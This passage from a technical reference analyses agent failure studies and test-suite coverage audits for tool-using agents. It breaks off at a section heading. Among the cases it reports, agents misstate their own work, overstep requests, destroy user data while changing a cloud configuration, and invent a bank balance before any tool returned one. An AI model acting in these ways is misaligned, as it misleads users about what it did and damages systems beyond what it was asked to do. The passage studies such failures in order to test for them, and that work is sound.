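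Different studies would probably give one Codex bug different labels. The agent had edited several files in a Java project when the harness shortened the conversation to save space. The shortened version left out the edits, so the agent made a new plan as though it had just started. If the developer complained, Tang and colleagues' method would record the episode, probably with lost context or a failure to follow instructions as the cause. Meta's classifiers might flag it for not following instructions. Chen and colleagues, who could read the technical discussion, attribute it to a text overflow that the harness handled badly.

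Even people with access to the code disagree about such cases. One user reported that Codex had overwritten changes to a file without asking, and suggested that the harness check whether a file has changed before editing it. A developer at OpenAI replied that they had tried something similar and that the problem had to be fixed in the model. Across the 255 issues, developers merged a change to the harness in 62 and blamed the model in 39. In most of the rest, they joined the discussion but didn't settle on what to fix. The cause that developers name in these discussions depends partly on what they think they can fix, so two competent engineers can reasonably name different causes.

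### A cloud-operations agent

The field studies so far concern coding agents or the software for building agents. Barke and colleagues also labelled 42 runs of Flash, an agent that works through troubleshooting guides for recurring incidents in production cloud services. The decisive error was misread tool output in 14 runs, failure to follow the instructions or plan in 10, missing information in 8, a system or connection failure in 6, and invented information in 4.

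This category list does include broken infrastructure, and 14% of the 42 runs fell into that category. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 28%. The researchers also chose runs with at least one agent failure, which may have excluded some runs where only the infrastructure failed.

One of these runs shows how a labelling tool can bias the diagnosis towards agent error. A database query failed because of a problem at the service's endpoint. The automatic checks mostly tested whether the agent had used the right query and chosen the right cluster of servers, so the judge model had plenty of evidence about the agent's choices and very little about the endpoint, and it picked the wrong kind of failure.

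### Which cause dominates

The leading cause changes with the evidence that each team collected.

| Study | What it counts | Leading category | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Traces from ordinary use | Instructions not followed (15.95% of traces) | Tool faults the agent handled well |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes a developer objected to | Explicit constraints violated (38.33% of episodes) | Outages, harness bugs and errors fixed quietly |
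| Li and colleagues | Failures in public GitHub records | External tool or interface failures (26.3%) | Misunderstandings that nobody files as a bug |
| Islam and colleagues | Bugs met while building agents | Logic mistakes (22.6% or 30.2%) | Failures that appear only in real use |
| Chen and colleagues | Discussed issues that depend on a model's response | Instructions not followed (26%) | Ordinary outages, which the study excludes |
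| Barke and colleagues (Flash) | Failed runs of one agent | Tool output misread (33%) | Runs in which only the infrastructure failed |

Averaging the percentages would be meaningless because they are shares of different things: traces, episodes, reports and failed runs. It would also be wrong to judge the importance of infrastructure by counting the studies for and against it. The two largest studies of real coding sessions were not designed to find outages, and the bug-tracker studies rely on records in which a visible technical fault is easier to report than a misunderstanding. Datadog's records show that calls to language models fail regularly, but not how many of those errors caused a task to fail.

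The sources agree on some points. Failure to follow instructions is the most common failure in three of the six studies and the second most common among the Flash runs, so it is very unlikely to be a quirk of one data set, at least for coding agents. But this label only describes what the agent did, so it doesn't show whether the model ignored the instruction or the harness had removed it.

Problems with tool calls appear in nearly every source that examines the agent's actions or the surrounding code. They include Meta's 14% of traces, the 62 boundary bugs with unexpected arguments, and the 14.9% of GitHub cases in which Li and colleagues found that the agent had misused a tool. The studies disagree about how much of the trouble starts with the agent and how much with the tool.

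Failures without an error message are common too. Tang and colleagues found misreported work in more than a fifth of their episodes, and Chen and colleagues found silent errors in 42% of theirs. Both figures are probably too low, because the teams could count only the failures that somebody had noticed.

None of these rankings can replace the airline's own, because its agent doesn't edit code and its customers don't write constraints the way programmers do. To produce its own ranking, the airline would need a random sample of complete traces, with the tool responses and harness version attached, so that the people labelling them could identify failures that began in the flight search or the harness.

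## Matching perturbation types to observed failures

A company that has labelled its deployment failures can check how many of them its test suite is designed to provoke. This requires a careful comparison of the failures with the suite's perturbations, but no new test runs. A suite is unlikely to reveal failures it never provokes, but covering every failure seen in the field doesn't make it predictive, because it can still get the rates wrong.

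### The procedure

1. List the perturbation types. For each one, record what changes, how long the change lasts, what the agent sees and which responses the scorer fails.
2. List the field failure categories, with their definitions and a few complete examples.
3. For each pair, write down what would count as a match.
4. Have two people apply these rules separately, then compare their answers and settle the differences.
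5. Enter each pair in a table as a full match, a partial match or no match.

Most matching rules need only two criteria: the perturbation creates the condition that led to the field failure, and the scorer fails the agent for the same wrong action. A test that meets both is a full match, and a test that meets only one is a partial match. Suppose the airline's agent sometimes changes a booking twice after a timeout. A test in which the flight search times out is a partial match, because the agent encounters a timeout but has no booking to change twice. For a full match, the timeout has to occur after the booking change has gone through, and the scorer has to check the number of changes.

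The rule should include how long a fault lasts, because duration can matter more than the type of fault. When Zhou and colleagues injected timeouts, a model with 3 billion parameters recovered in 47.7% of cases after a single timeout, but in 14.6% when the timeout recurred on retries, up to three times.

Matching whole categories is quicker than matching individual failures, but less accurate. Li and colleagues tried both when comparing their taxonomy with MAST, the list of 14 failure modes. Matching by category found MAST counterparts for 17 of 50 randomly chosen GitHub failures. Inspecting the same 50 individually found only 11, and the two methods disagreed on 14 of the failures. A team that starts with categories should therefore check a random sample of individual failures before trusting the result.

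### Two measures

Coverage is the share of observed field failures that have a matching perturbation. If m_i is 1 when failure i has a match and 0 when it doesn't, and w_i is the weight given to that failure, then

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If every weight is 1, each cause counts in proportion to the number of failures it produces, so coverage reflects frequency. Setting w_i to the cost of the failure weights coverage by severity instead. The two figures can differ widely. If the airline's suite covers rate limits and vague instructions, it covers 240 of the month's 398 failures, or 60%. But if one of the other 158 was a deletion that cost $1 million, and every other failure cost $20, coverage weighted by cost is under 0.5%.

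The converse measure is the share of perturbation types that match something seen in the field:

$$D = \frac{\sum_t v_t s_t}{\sum_t v_t}$$

s_t is 1 if type t matches an observed failure and 0 otherwise, and v_t can be 1, the number of test cases of that type, or the severity of the failure it imitates. A low overall value may mean that the suite tests things that rarely happen, or that they happen but are missing from the field data. It doesn't justify dropping a test for a rare disaster.

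Both measures should appear twice, once counting only full matches and once counting partial matches too. Giving partial matches half a point would hide how much the result depends on them.

Most audits of this kind have concerned security. Kumar and colleagues found no cases without an attacker in InjecAgent, and *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a finding that most of 40 agent-security benchmarks test risks from outside the agent.

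### A worked audit

The audit below compares the 22 perturbation types in AgentRobustBench with the seven symptoms that Tang and colleagues found in coding sessions. It is an illustration made for this reference from the published definitions and examples, and no second person has applied the matching rules. AgentRobustBench is a general test of tool calls, so it can't be expected to cover programming well.

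| Field symptom | Share of episodes | Closest perturbation types | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Misleading tool metadata (4 types) | Partial | The user asks for a cheap or quick option and the agent picks another, but the field examples involve no misleading metadata |
| Misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Typos, reworded requests | Partial | The agent may act on a wrong reading, but the test request is not ambiguous |
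| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | None | None | The scorer reads only the tool call |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | None | None | The agent writes no programs |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | None | None | There is no project to inspect |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | None | None | Nothing tempts the agent to do extra work |
| Issued a malformed command or tool call | 2.87% | Duplicate tool names (5 types), reworded parameter descriptions | Partial | Wrong arguments fail the test, but the field examples involve shells, file paths and platforms |

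No symptom has a full match, so strict coverage is 0%. The partial matches add up to 68.15%, but this counts some episodes twice, because 30% of episodes have more than one symptom. If every episode with a misread request or a malformed call also had a constraint violation, the three symptoms would cover only 38.33% of episodes. The true figure for partial matches is therefore between 38.33% and 68.15%. Tang and colleagues have published the label data, so an auditor could count the episodes directly.

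An auditor also has to decide whether an episode counts as covered when only one of its two symptoms is matched. In 27.56% of the episodes with misreported work, or about 6% of all episodes, the agent had also violated a constraint. If a suite matches only one of these symptoms, the episodes count as covered only if the auditor accepts a single match. Requiring a match for every symptom is better for a team that wants to know whether its suite would have revealed the whole problem.

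Much of the result depends on the first row. In one of the metadata tests, the user asks for the cheapest available tool, so an agent that chooses a more expensive one has ignored an instruction. But the test provokes this with misleading metadata, whereas Tang and colleagues traced 74% of constraint violations to a failure to follow a clear instruction. An agent could learn to read tool descriptions carefully and still ask for confirmation after a developer has told it to stop. A second auditor could reasonably reject this match, which would lower coverage including partial matches to between 27% and 30%.

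Weighting by severity makes the match look even weaker. In one constraint violation from the study, an agent helping to set up passwordless login changed the cloud configuration in a way that destroyed existing user data, then proposed changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. The table lists this episode as the same partial match as one in which an agent ignored a request to stop asking questions. Faulty code, which has no match, also becomes more important, since it appears in 18% of all episodes but in about 52% of the 1,372 that damaged code or another part of the system.

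The third row shows how a scorer can exclude a whole kind of failure. One of the clean runs that Zhou and colleagues print gets full marks even though the model states a bank balance before any tool has returned one. The user asks for her balance, and the model writes a correct request for it but tells her in the same message that it is $1,000.

Conversely, 12 of the 22 perturbation types (55%) at least partly match an observed failure. These types supply about 47% of the perturbed test samples. The ten unmatched types include all six runtime errors. The study relied on developers' complaints and could hardly have detected most outages, so the lack of matches doesn't show that the runtime tests are useless.

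The empty rows can also serve as a list of tests to write. Zhou and colleagues found eight kinds of failure on GitHub that their benchmark doesn't include. In one, the agent presents data without having called the tool, which resembles misreported work. In another, a tool reports success without changing anything. They expect they can add four of the eight with their existing method, but the other four need tools that actually run.

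### The same suite against bug reports

The result changes when the field data are the 1,196 GitHub failures that Li and colleagues collected. Each failure has only one type, so the shares can be added.

The largest type, at 26.3%, is failure of an external tool or interface. All six runtime errors create this condition, but whether they also test the right action depends on how long the real fault lasted. Retrying is correct if a service is down briefly, and the perturbation then fully matches the failure, but retrying won't help if the service has permanently changed its interface. Li and colleagues looked for fixes in 50 failures that arose while agents were carrying out actions. Ten of the cases with a visible fix had a cause outside the agent, and developers had fixed all ten outside it. An agent that retries more often might have prevented few of those failures.

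The second-largest type of failure, at 14.9%, is the agent misusing a tool. This partly matches the perturbations with duplicate tool names and those with reworded parameter descriptions.

| | Coding sessions | GitHub failures (two largest types only) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, full matches | 0% | 0% to 26.3% |
| Coverage, full and partial matches | 38.3% to 68.2% | 41.2% |
| Perturbation types with a match | 12 of 22 | 12 of 22 |
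| Runtime errors with a match | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Each audit matches twelve perturbation types, but only six types match in both. A company that shortened the suite using the coding sessions might drop the runtime errors. If it used the two largest GitHub types instead, it would keep the runtime errors but might drop the misleading metadata. A company should run the audit on its own labelled traces before it removes any type.

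### Why similar names mislead

An injected timeout and an agent's malformed call could both count as "tool failures", but they require opposite responses. After a brief timeout, the agent should usually repeat the same call, at least when repeating it is harmless, as with a flight search. After a malformed call, it should change the arguments, because the same call will fail again. A test that rewards repetition can't show whether an agent corrects its own mistakes, and an agent trained to pass it might repeat those mistakes more often.

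Even a test's description can be misleading. Zhou and colleagues summarize "schema drift" as an error message about a parameter that is no longer valid. An agent that receives such a message should look for the new parameter. But the harness actually sends a message that the tool's *response* did not match its declared format, and it gives the agent credit for repeating its original call. An auditor who read only the summary would match this test to failures caused by a changed interface. Auditors therefore need the exact text the agent receives and the scoring rule, as well as the test's name.

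### How many failures to label

The absence of a failure type from the field data is weak evidence that it doesn't occur. Suppose the airline labels 100 randomly chosen failures and none involves two passengers with similar names. If such cases made up 3% of all failures, the chance of seeing none in the sample would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The airline therefore can't rule out a true share of about 3%, which would be 12 failures a month. In general, when a cause is absent from n randomly sampled failures, the upper 95% bound on its share is about 3/n, so lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 failures.

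Finding rare disasters by random sampling takes far more labeled episodes. Only 11 of Tang and colleagues' 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. At that rate, a team would have to label about 4,400 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one. It makes more sense to search incident reports and deletion records for such cases, and to keep them out of the frequency estimates.

Ranking two common causes takes a different calculation. If their true shares are a and b, and no failure has both labels, the number of labelled failures needed is roughly

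$$n \approx \frac{8(a+b)}{(a-b)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance that a conventional test at the 5% level will detect the difference. It takes about 400 failures to distinguish a cause of 30% of failures from a cause of 20%, and about 8,400 to distinguish 22% from 20%. For most purposes the second comparison isn't worth the labelling, and the team can treat the two causes as equally common. Where failures can have several labels, a and b should count only failures with exactly one of the two labels.

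Coverage is easier to estimate. A random sample of about 100 failures gives a margin of error of at most ten percentage points, and a sample of about 400 gives at most five.

All these numbers are right only if the failures are independent, and often they aren't. In Tang and colleagues' data, 52% of sessions that followed a troubled session in the same repository had a problem, compared with 34% of those that followed a trouble-free one. If each customer contributes five failures and the correlation between them is 0.2, the airline needs 1.8 times as many labels. Sampling one failure per customer avoids this, but then the airline has to weight each sampled failure by the number of failures that customer had.

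### Reweighting the test results

A suite's overall score depends on how many test cases of each type it includes. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 50.2% on the perturbed samples of AgentRobustBench. A third of those samples are runtime errors, partly because runtime errors can be applied to all 199 tasks. A company that knows how often its agents encounter each condition can weight the results by those frequencies instead.

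The effect can be large. The table compares o4-mini with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on the runtime errors alone. Rate limits make up a sixth of the errors if all six types have equal weight, but they made up 60% of the errors in Datadog's February records and almost a third in March. The other five types share the remaining weight equally in the table. Datadog's records concern calls to language models, so they only illustrate how much a mix can vary.

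| Rate limits as a share of errors | o4-mini | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 43.2% | 36.8% |
| One third | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 60% | 24.4% | 34.1% |

The model that does better on the benchmark's own mix does clearly worse on the February mix. However, reweighting doesn't correct flaws in the original scores. o4-mini scored only 7% on rate limits, and the benchmark gives no credit for telling the user to wait. Since the limit in the error message is per minute, an immediate retry would probably fail in real use.

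The weights have to be exposures. Shares of failures are easier to find, but using them in the same way counts an agent's weaknesses twice, because a condition produces many failures partly when the agent handles it badly. Failure shares do have a proper use in comparing a new agent with the current one. If q_k is the share of the current agent's failures that come from condition k, then

$$\frac{F_{\text{new}}}{F_{\text{old}}} = \sum_k q_k\,\frac{f_{k,\text{new}}}{f_{k,\text{old}}}$$

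At the airline, rate limits cause 10% of failures, vague instructions 50% and everything else 40%. In the laboratory, the rival agent fails a quarter as often on rate limits, 1.3 times as often on vague instructions and equally often on the rest. Weighting these ratios by each cause's share of failures gives a total of about 1.08, so the rival would have roughly 8% more failures, which agrees with the earlier count of 428 compared with 398. The calculation needs no exposure figures, but it assumes that exposure stays the same and that the laboratory ratios hold in the field.

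A small sample can make reweighted scores too uncertain to compare models. Suppose a company has labelled only 20 tool errors, and 12 of them are rate limits. The true share of rate limits could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which puts o4-mini's reweighted score between 15% and 35%. At 15% the two models are about level, and at 35% o4-mini is far ahead. The company should then report the results for each condition separately, and label more errors before combining the results.

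Reweighting also cannot account for unmatched failures, because they have no test results to weight. In the GitHub audit, the two largest types leave 59% of failures outside the calculation. The coding sessions have no full match, so a reweighted AgentRobustBench score would provide almost no information about how often coding agents fail developers.

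## Why easy perturbations miss common causes

Most of the coding failures that had no match in the audit would be awkward to test automatically, because they need a real project and a grader that inspects the finished work. Testers have limited time and money, so they mostly use perturbations that are easy to generate and score, whether or not these matter in deployment. This tendency, called convenience bias, doesn't require carelessness, because each shortcut is reasonable on its own.

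### Five shortcuts

Zhou and colleagues used shortcuts that saved time and money in building and running their benchmark. They chose their source benchmarks partly because the licences allow redistribution. They then used language models and simple rules to produce the perturbations, which took less than an hour on a laptop and under $10 in fees. A small model can finish all 3,721 samples in about five minutes on one graphics processor, and a program scores the results.

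| Shortcut | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|
| A program or language model generates the change | Changes that depend on why a user would change her mind, or on whether an action can be undone |
| The change enters at one interface, usually the tool call | Faults in the harness or its server, and conflicts between tools |
| The original answer stays correct | Changes to what the agent should do, and damage that the original grader never looks for |
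| The test runs without a person | Corrections, approvals and second thoughts in the middle of a task |
| The tasks come from an earlier suite | Whatever the earlier tasks lack, such as data that persists between calls |

Single-turn tasks, for example, can't include a second message from the customer. Zhou and colleagues left out eight kinds of GitHub failure, four of which need working tools. Those four include a tool that returns an outdated copy of the data and one that fails because the agent skipped an earlier step.

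Reporting only how far a perturbation lowers the score also hides failures that happen with or without the perturbation. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 traces of file, spreadsheet and database tasks without injected tool faults. The three models, all now old, sometimes guessed a database's structure instead of checking it, or replaced something they couldn't find with something similar. An agent with these habits could still get a perfect 1 on the ratio that Rabanser and colleagues use, because the habits lower its success rate on both the original and the perturbed tasks.

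### Instructions that change during a session

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, but real users often add to their requests or change them. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turned recorded coding sessions into benchmark tasks, and 87.6% of the tasks draw on something the user said after the opening message. About 14% span several sessions. In one set of these longer tasks, a description based on the first message alone fully covered 26% of the requirements, compared with 75% for one based on the whole episode. The sample includes only sessions that could become benchmark tasks, but later instructions are clearly a normal part of such work.

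*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how coding agents handle changes made while they work. The researchers let the agent start, saved its state, and continued from that point twice, once without interference and once with a change such as a collaborator's edit or a revised goal. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones, and all 17 systems did worse after the change.

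One case shows why the original tests aren't enough. A collaborator added an interface to Django, a web framework. The agent used it at first, but then removed it while fixing its assigned bug. All 39 original tests still passed. Only an extra check, written for the changed situation, revealed that the collaborator's work was gone. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found a similar problem with code that passes its unit tests without meeting security requirements. It reports 170 confirmed silent failures in 1,030 traces.

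Huang and colleagues weight their 12 kinds of change equally, regardless of how often each occurs in practice, so the 25% doesn't estimate how often agents fail when plans change in real projects. On two kinds, outdated evidence and changes to tools or sessions, no system earned any credit for succeeding both with and without the change. These conditions may be very hard, or the checks may be too strict, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

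Later instructions can also help. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the same 61 programming tasks in three ways. The models completed 40.3% when the first message contained every requirement, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of what was still broken. Each extra message gives the agent another chance to work on the code. New requests in this benchmark only add to earlier ones and arrive after the agent has finished responding, while the changes in *SWE-Shift* can invalidate work in progress. Even so, 11.4% of the requirements that had been working failed when the researchers rechecked them at a later stage.

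Splitting an instruction into pieces is therefore a poor way to simulate a user who changes her mind. *DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, excludes revisions that are only pieces of what a user would naturally have said in the previous message. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes a more natural kind of revision, the "late caveat", in which the user mentions an existing condition just as the agent is about to act. The airline's customer might say at the last moment that her mother is on the same reservation and has to keep the original flight. Because the condition was part of the task all along, the tester can write one answer key and vary only when the customer mentions it.

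Tests of this kind need a workspace that persists, a real or simulated user, and often a separate grader for each stage. Huang and colleagues allow up to a million tokens per continuation, so their 1,080 pairs could use up to 2.16 billion tokens for one system. Feng and colleagues developed the tests and the reference solution for each task separately, and people reviewed the tasks before and after trial runs with four models. The airline could start with a few dozen scripted conversations, which would cost far less because each needs only a few tool calls.

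### Tools that report success but return the wrong data

A wrapper can easily replace a result with an error message. Imitating a service that answers the wrong question is harder, because its wrong answers have to be consistent with one another. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research APIs. Eleven reported success for at least one such request while ignoring part of it or cutting the results short. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large.

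Suppose the airline's agent is counting how many of Friday's 40 flights leave after 11 a.m. but gets the name of the filter slightly wrong. The service ignores the filter and returns 40. Retrying, the usual remedy for a timeout, returns 40 again. The agent could discover the fault by also counting the flights that don't leave after 11. The service would return 40 for that query too, so the two counts would add up to 80 instead of 40.

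To test this, Dip and colleagues put faults that last the whole run inside small local services with known data. Without safeguards, seven open models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of faulty runs, and three GPT-5.6 models did so in 70.2%. When warned that a result had failed a consistency check, the open models still gave a wrong count in 70.1%. The figure fell to 18.2% when the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", and to 1.7% when the harness withheld the suspect number. A grader that accepts only the right number would miss most of that last improvement, because the agents mostly abstained instead of finding the right count, so Dip and colleagues grade each answer as correct, unknown or wrong.

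In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such failures in ToolUniverse, which connects agents to scientific databases. A small program called a wrapper passes each request to the database's API and reformats the response. The researchers used a language model to find discrepancies between websites, documentation and APIs, and turned these into test cases. Two of the researchers checked 198 cases by hand, covering 15 databases and similar resources, and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper.

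Missing data was the most common problem. AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows on its website how likely each peptide is to be active, but its API omits these figures. The API of BV-BRC, a database of bacteria and viruses, returns identifiers that link a genome to other databases, but the wrapper removes them. A fault injector placed between the agent and the wrapper would treat these incomplete results as the clean baseline.

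The audit used cases designed to expose suspected problems, so its results don't imply that 46% of requests fail. It also counts functions that a website offers but its API lacks, which is a different problem from wrong data. The agent used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. A better model might have detected and reported more of the 77 failures that arose before the data reached the agent, but it could not have prevented them.

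Finding unknown faults in real tools requires people who understand the data and can compare what the agent received with the original source. Testing known faults takes much less work because a program can calculate the right answer from the stored records. Dip and colleagues needed only 72 short runs per fault type for each model and safeguard.

### Calls that succeed separately and fail together

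An agent has €1,500 for a trip and, to save time, books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, but their total exceeds the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A grader that checks each call separately would find nothing wrong with either.

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) uses this example to introduce eight ways an agent's actions can leave the outside world in the wrong state. The right-hand column below is an inference from the paper's definitions.

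| Anomaly | Example | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent gets no confirmation of a payment and pays again | A count of payments at the provider |
| Missing effect | The agent assumes an unconfirmed payment went through and completes the order | The provider's record of whether it went through |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent refunds a payment without knowing whether it happened | Payment and refund records |
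| Residue | The agent abandons a trip but can't get the fare back | Refund rules and a check of total spending |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before an approval that never comes | An approver who can refuse |
| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose reservation the agent later cancels | A record of which actions relied on the reservation |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file | A second agent at work |
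| Phantom effect | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | A simulated outsider who reacts |

The list comes from reasoning about possible sequences of events, so it doesn't show how common any of them is, but it does help explain why automatic generators leave out this class. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. MCP has optional fields for whether a tool only reads data, can destroy data, can safely be run twice or interacts with outside systems. About 26% of the tools had none of the four filled in, or 47% after excluding one publisher that supplied nearly half the collection. None of these fields covers whether an action can be reversed or how to check whether it took place.

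A program that generates tests from tool descriptions therefore can't rely on those descriptions to learn which bookings are refundable. Someone has to find out and build the rule into a simulated service. For the trip example, an engineer might need a few days to build a refund rule, a spending check and two simulated services, and each run would be short. The work grows with the number of tools because the problems come from combinations of tools, and ten tools make 45 pairs.

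### Restarts and lost state

Companies often run agents in containers, packages of software that a hosting platform treats as disposable and can stop, restart or replace. But an agent may have stored a conversation or a half-finished task inside its container. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source systems built with the agent framework LangGraph. Of the 265 that need to keep information between requests, 37.4% would lose it in a restart and 41.5% would lose it when the platform replaced the container, as it does in an ordinary update.

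At the airline, a refund might be waiting for a supervisor's approval when engineers install a new version. If the paused task is stored only in the container, it is lost, and no tool call returns an error. Of the 56 systems in the study that pause for human input and could be assessed, 23 would lose the paused task in a restart.

These figures come from reading code and configuration files. To check them, Mastouri and colleagues ran 12 of the systems and triggered restarts, replacements and crashes. Fourteen of the 16 predicted failures occurred. The other two were predicted for one system, whose container image had safeguards that the public files didn't show. Public projects may be less carefully deployed than commercial products, and the study counts vulnerable systems rather than users who lost anything. But updates are routine, so a system with this weakness is likely to meet the condition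 that triggers it eventually.

A fault injector at the tool interface can't produce this failure because the container keeps running, so the test has to include the actual deployment. Mastouri and colleagues routed each system's model calls through a program that could delay a request for up to 60 seconds, which gave them time to interrupt a task midway. To test memory after the restart, they asked about an earlier conversation and checked whether the relevant messages still reached the model, so nobody had to judge the answer.

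Running other people's systems took a lot of work, and only 102 of the 433 met the technical requirements and had images the researchers could build or download. A company that tests its own deployment avoids most of that effort. The researchers also derived 14 requirements for a safe deployment. Developers can check nine of them from the code and configuration without running anything, so for some failures in this class, the missing test takes less work than injecting a timeout.

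One of the requirements is enough time to shut down. LangGraph's production server gives running tasks up to 180 seconds to finish, but Docker, a common container platform, stops the container after 10 seconds by default. All eight production-server deployments that the researchers could assess kept the 10-second default. In the two they ran, the server later resumed the interrupted task and repeated the interrupted step. A step that had already charged a customer's card could therefore have charged it again.

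### Actions repeated after an uncertain result

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, measured how often this kind of repetition happens in a controlled setting. An operation is idempotent if performing it twice has the same effect as performing it once. Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases in which the agent had to add an alert, update a ticket or move a case to its next stage. Xu then replayed these responses through different harnesses while crashing the harness, losing responses or delivering requests twice. A separate record at the target system showed what had happened there.

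Each of three simple harnesses repeated an action in 117 of 200 trials with a crash or a duplicate request. The full harness, which gives every action a fixed identity that the target uses to reject repeats, did so in none. In a later experiment with lost or delayed responses, each simple harness repeated an action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full harness again did so in none. The 66 depends heavily on the mix of operations, because the simple harnesses repeated every alert and ticket update but no change of stage. The target rejected the second request for a change of stage because it accepted one only from the correct previous stage. With a different mix, the same harnesses could have repeated an action in anywhere from 0 to 100 of the trials.

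Preventing duplicates also didn't establish whether the action had taken place. Xu switched off the step in which the full harness queries the target after a crash to find out what happened. The harness still repeated nothing, but it couldn't determine the outcome in any of the 100 trials with a crash just after the action. This harness would pass a test that only counts duplicates, although the airline's customer wouldn't know whether she had a seat.

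A wrapper can easily inject this fault, but the target has to keep its state so that the tester can count the changes. Xu used stored responses to run 7,513 trials on each of two operating systems without new model calls, but this design tests only the harness. The airline would have to run the model live, perhaps a few hundred times, to learn whether it would retry, look up the booking or tell the customer that the result is uncertain. Because Xu built both the harness and the target, the results show how the failure works but not how often it occurs in deployed agents.

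### The case for the easy tests

The harder tests lack some of the control that makes easy ones informative. Zhou and colleagues inject every runtime error at the first call so that all models face it at the same step. In *SWE-Shift*, two agents may be at quite different stages of the work when the same scheduled change arrives. However, fixing the step hides any effect of timing, which can be large. The rate at which GPT-6 Astra succeeded both with and without the change was 20 points lower for late changes than for early ones, while GLM-5.3-Flash's was three points higher.

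Easy perturbations also cost less, so testers can run more cases more often. The study by Feng and colleagues had only 61 tasks, and its best model completed just one more than four others did, a gap that chance could easily produce. Easy cases also suit regression checks because they will still work next year. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that findings about live databases, by contrast, go out of date when the databases change.

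Easy tests might also reveal a general weakness, such as carelessness about tool results, that causes other failures. Zhou and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained a small model on perturbed wording and confusing tool choices, and its accuracy on misleading metadata rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. An equally large training set that included misleading metadata raised it to 30.3%, so the model got a little over a third of that improvement without direct practice. But this transfer was between two easy perturbation families within one benchmark, so it doesn't show that an agent that handles timeouts well will also cope with a late caveat or a lost response.

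Supporting that claim would require results for the same agents on both kinds of test. With 17 agents, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. It would also have to remain after adjusting for performance on clean tasks, because capable agents tend to do better on everything. Zhou's benchmark and *SWE-Shift* have no model in common, so their published results can't be compared this way.

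An experiment would be more convincing. The airline could train its agent on simple timeouts alone, record a prediction, and then count duplicate bookings in a test where the response is lost after the change has gone through. The training could raise or lower that count. The training that helped Zhou and colleagues' model with runtime errors seems to have made it more persistent, and an agent that retries more readily could make more duplicate bookings.

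## What software testing and image recognition found about artificial faults

None of the agent studies described so far included an experiment like that, but researchers in two older fields have tested whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. Software engineers compared planted bugs with bugs that programmers had actually made, and image recognition researchers compared digitally damaged photographs with naturally difficult ones.

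### Mutation testing

We can't count the bugs that a set of tests misses without knowing how many bugs there are, so mutation testing adds artificial ones. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or "more than" in place of "at least". The tests detect a mutant if at least one of them passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. Their mutation score is the share of mutants they detect.

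Few real bugs consist of one swapped symbol, so the method relies on the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests that detect simple faults will also detect more complicated ones. Suppose the airline's program should refund any cancellation made at least 24 hours before departure. A mutant changes this to "more than 24 hours", and a test with a cancellation exactly 24 hours ahead detects it. The same test would expose a real bug that loses a few seconds when the program converts times.

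Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked the hypothesis on 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they compared two versions of the developers' tests that differed in a single test, so that only one version exposed the bug. For 73% of the bugs, that version also detected more mutants, and they counted these bugs as coupled to the additional mutants.

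Code coverage explains some of that coupling, because a test that runs previously untested code will detect more mutants for that reason alone. The mutation score rose in 94% of the comparisons where the added test reached new code and in 59% of those where it didn't. In the second group, the added test detected only two more mutants on average.

That leaves 95 bugs without a coupled mutant. Better rules for making mutants could have imitated 32 of them, including one where the program looked for the first dot in a name instead of the last. Just and colleagues found no suitable rule for the other 63, about one in six of all the bugs studied. To fix most of these, the programmer had to change or rewrite the algorithm. The 73% also covers only bugs that an automated test can reproduce, because the researchers dropped any of the 1,179 candidate fixes that they couldn't reproduce or isolate.

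Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) found a similar result in Google's code. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, they examined 1,502 high-priority bugs in four programming languages and found coupled mutants for 70%. They inspected 50 of the remaining bugs by hand and found no obvious mutation rule for 23 of them. Some of the 23 were subtle changes to configurations, and others were mistakes in a higher-level specification. If the 50 are typical, bugs with no obvious mutation rule make up about 14% of the total. The study left out 222 fixes to widely shared code because each would have required too many tests, so its results may apply less well to bugs that affect many components at once.

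### Why coupling doesn't make the score reliable

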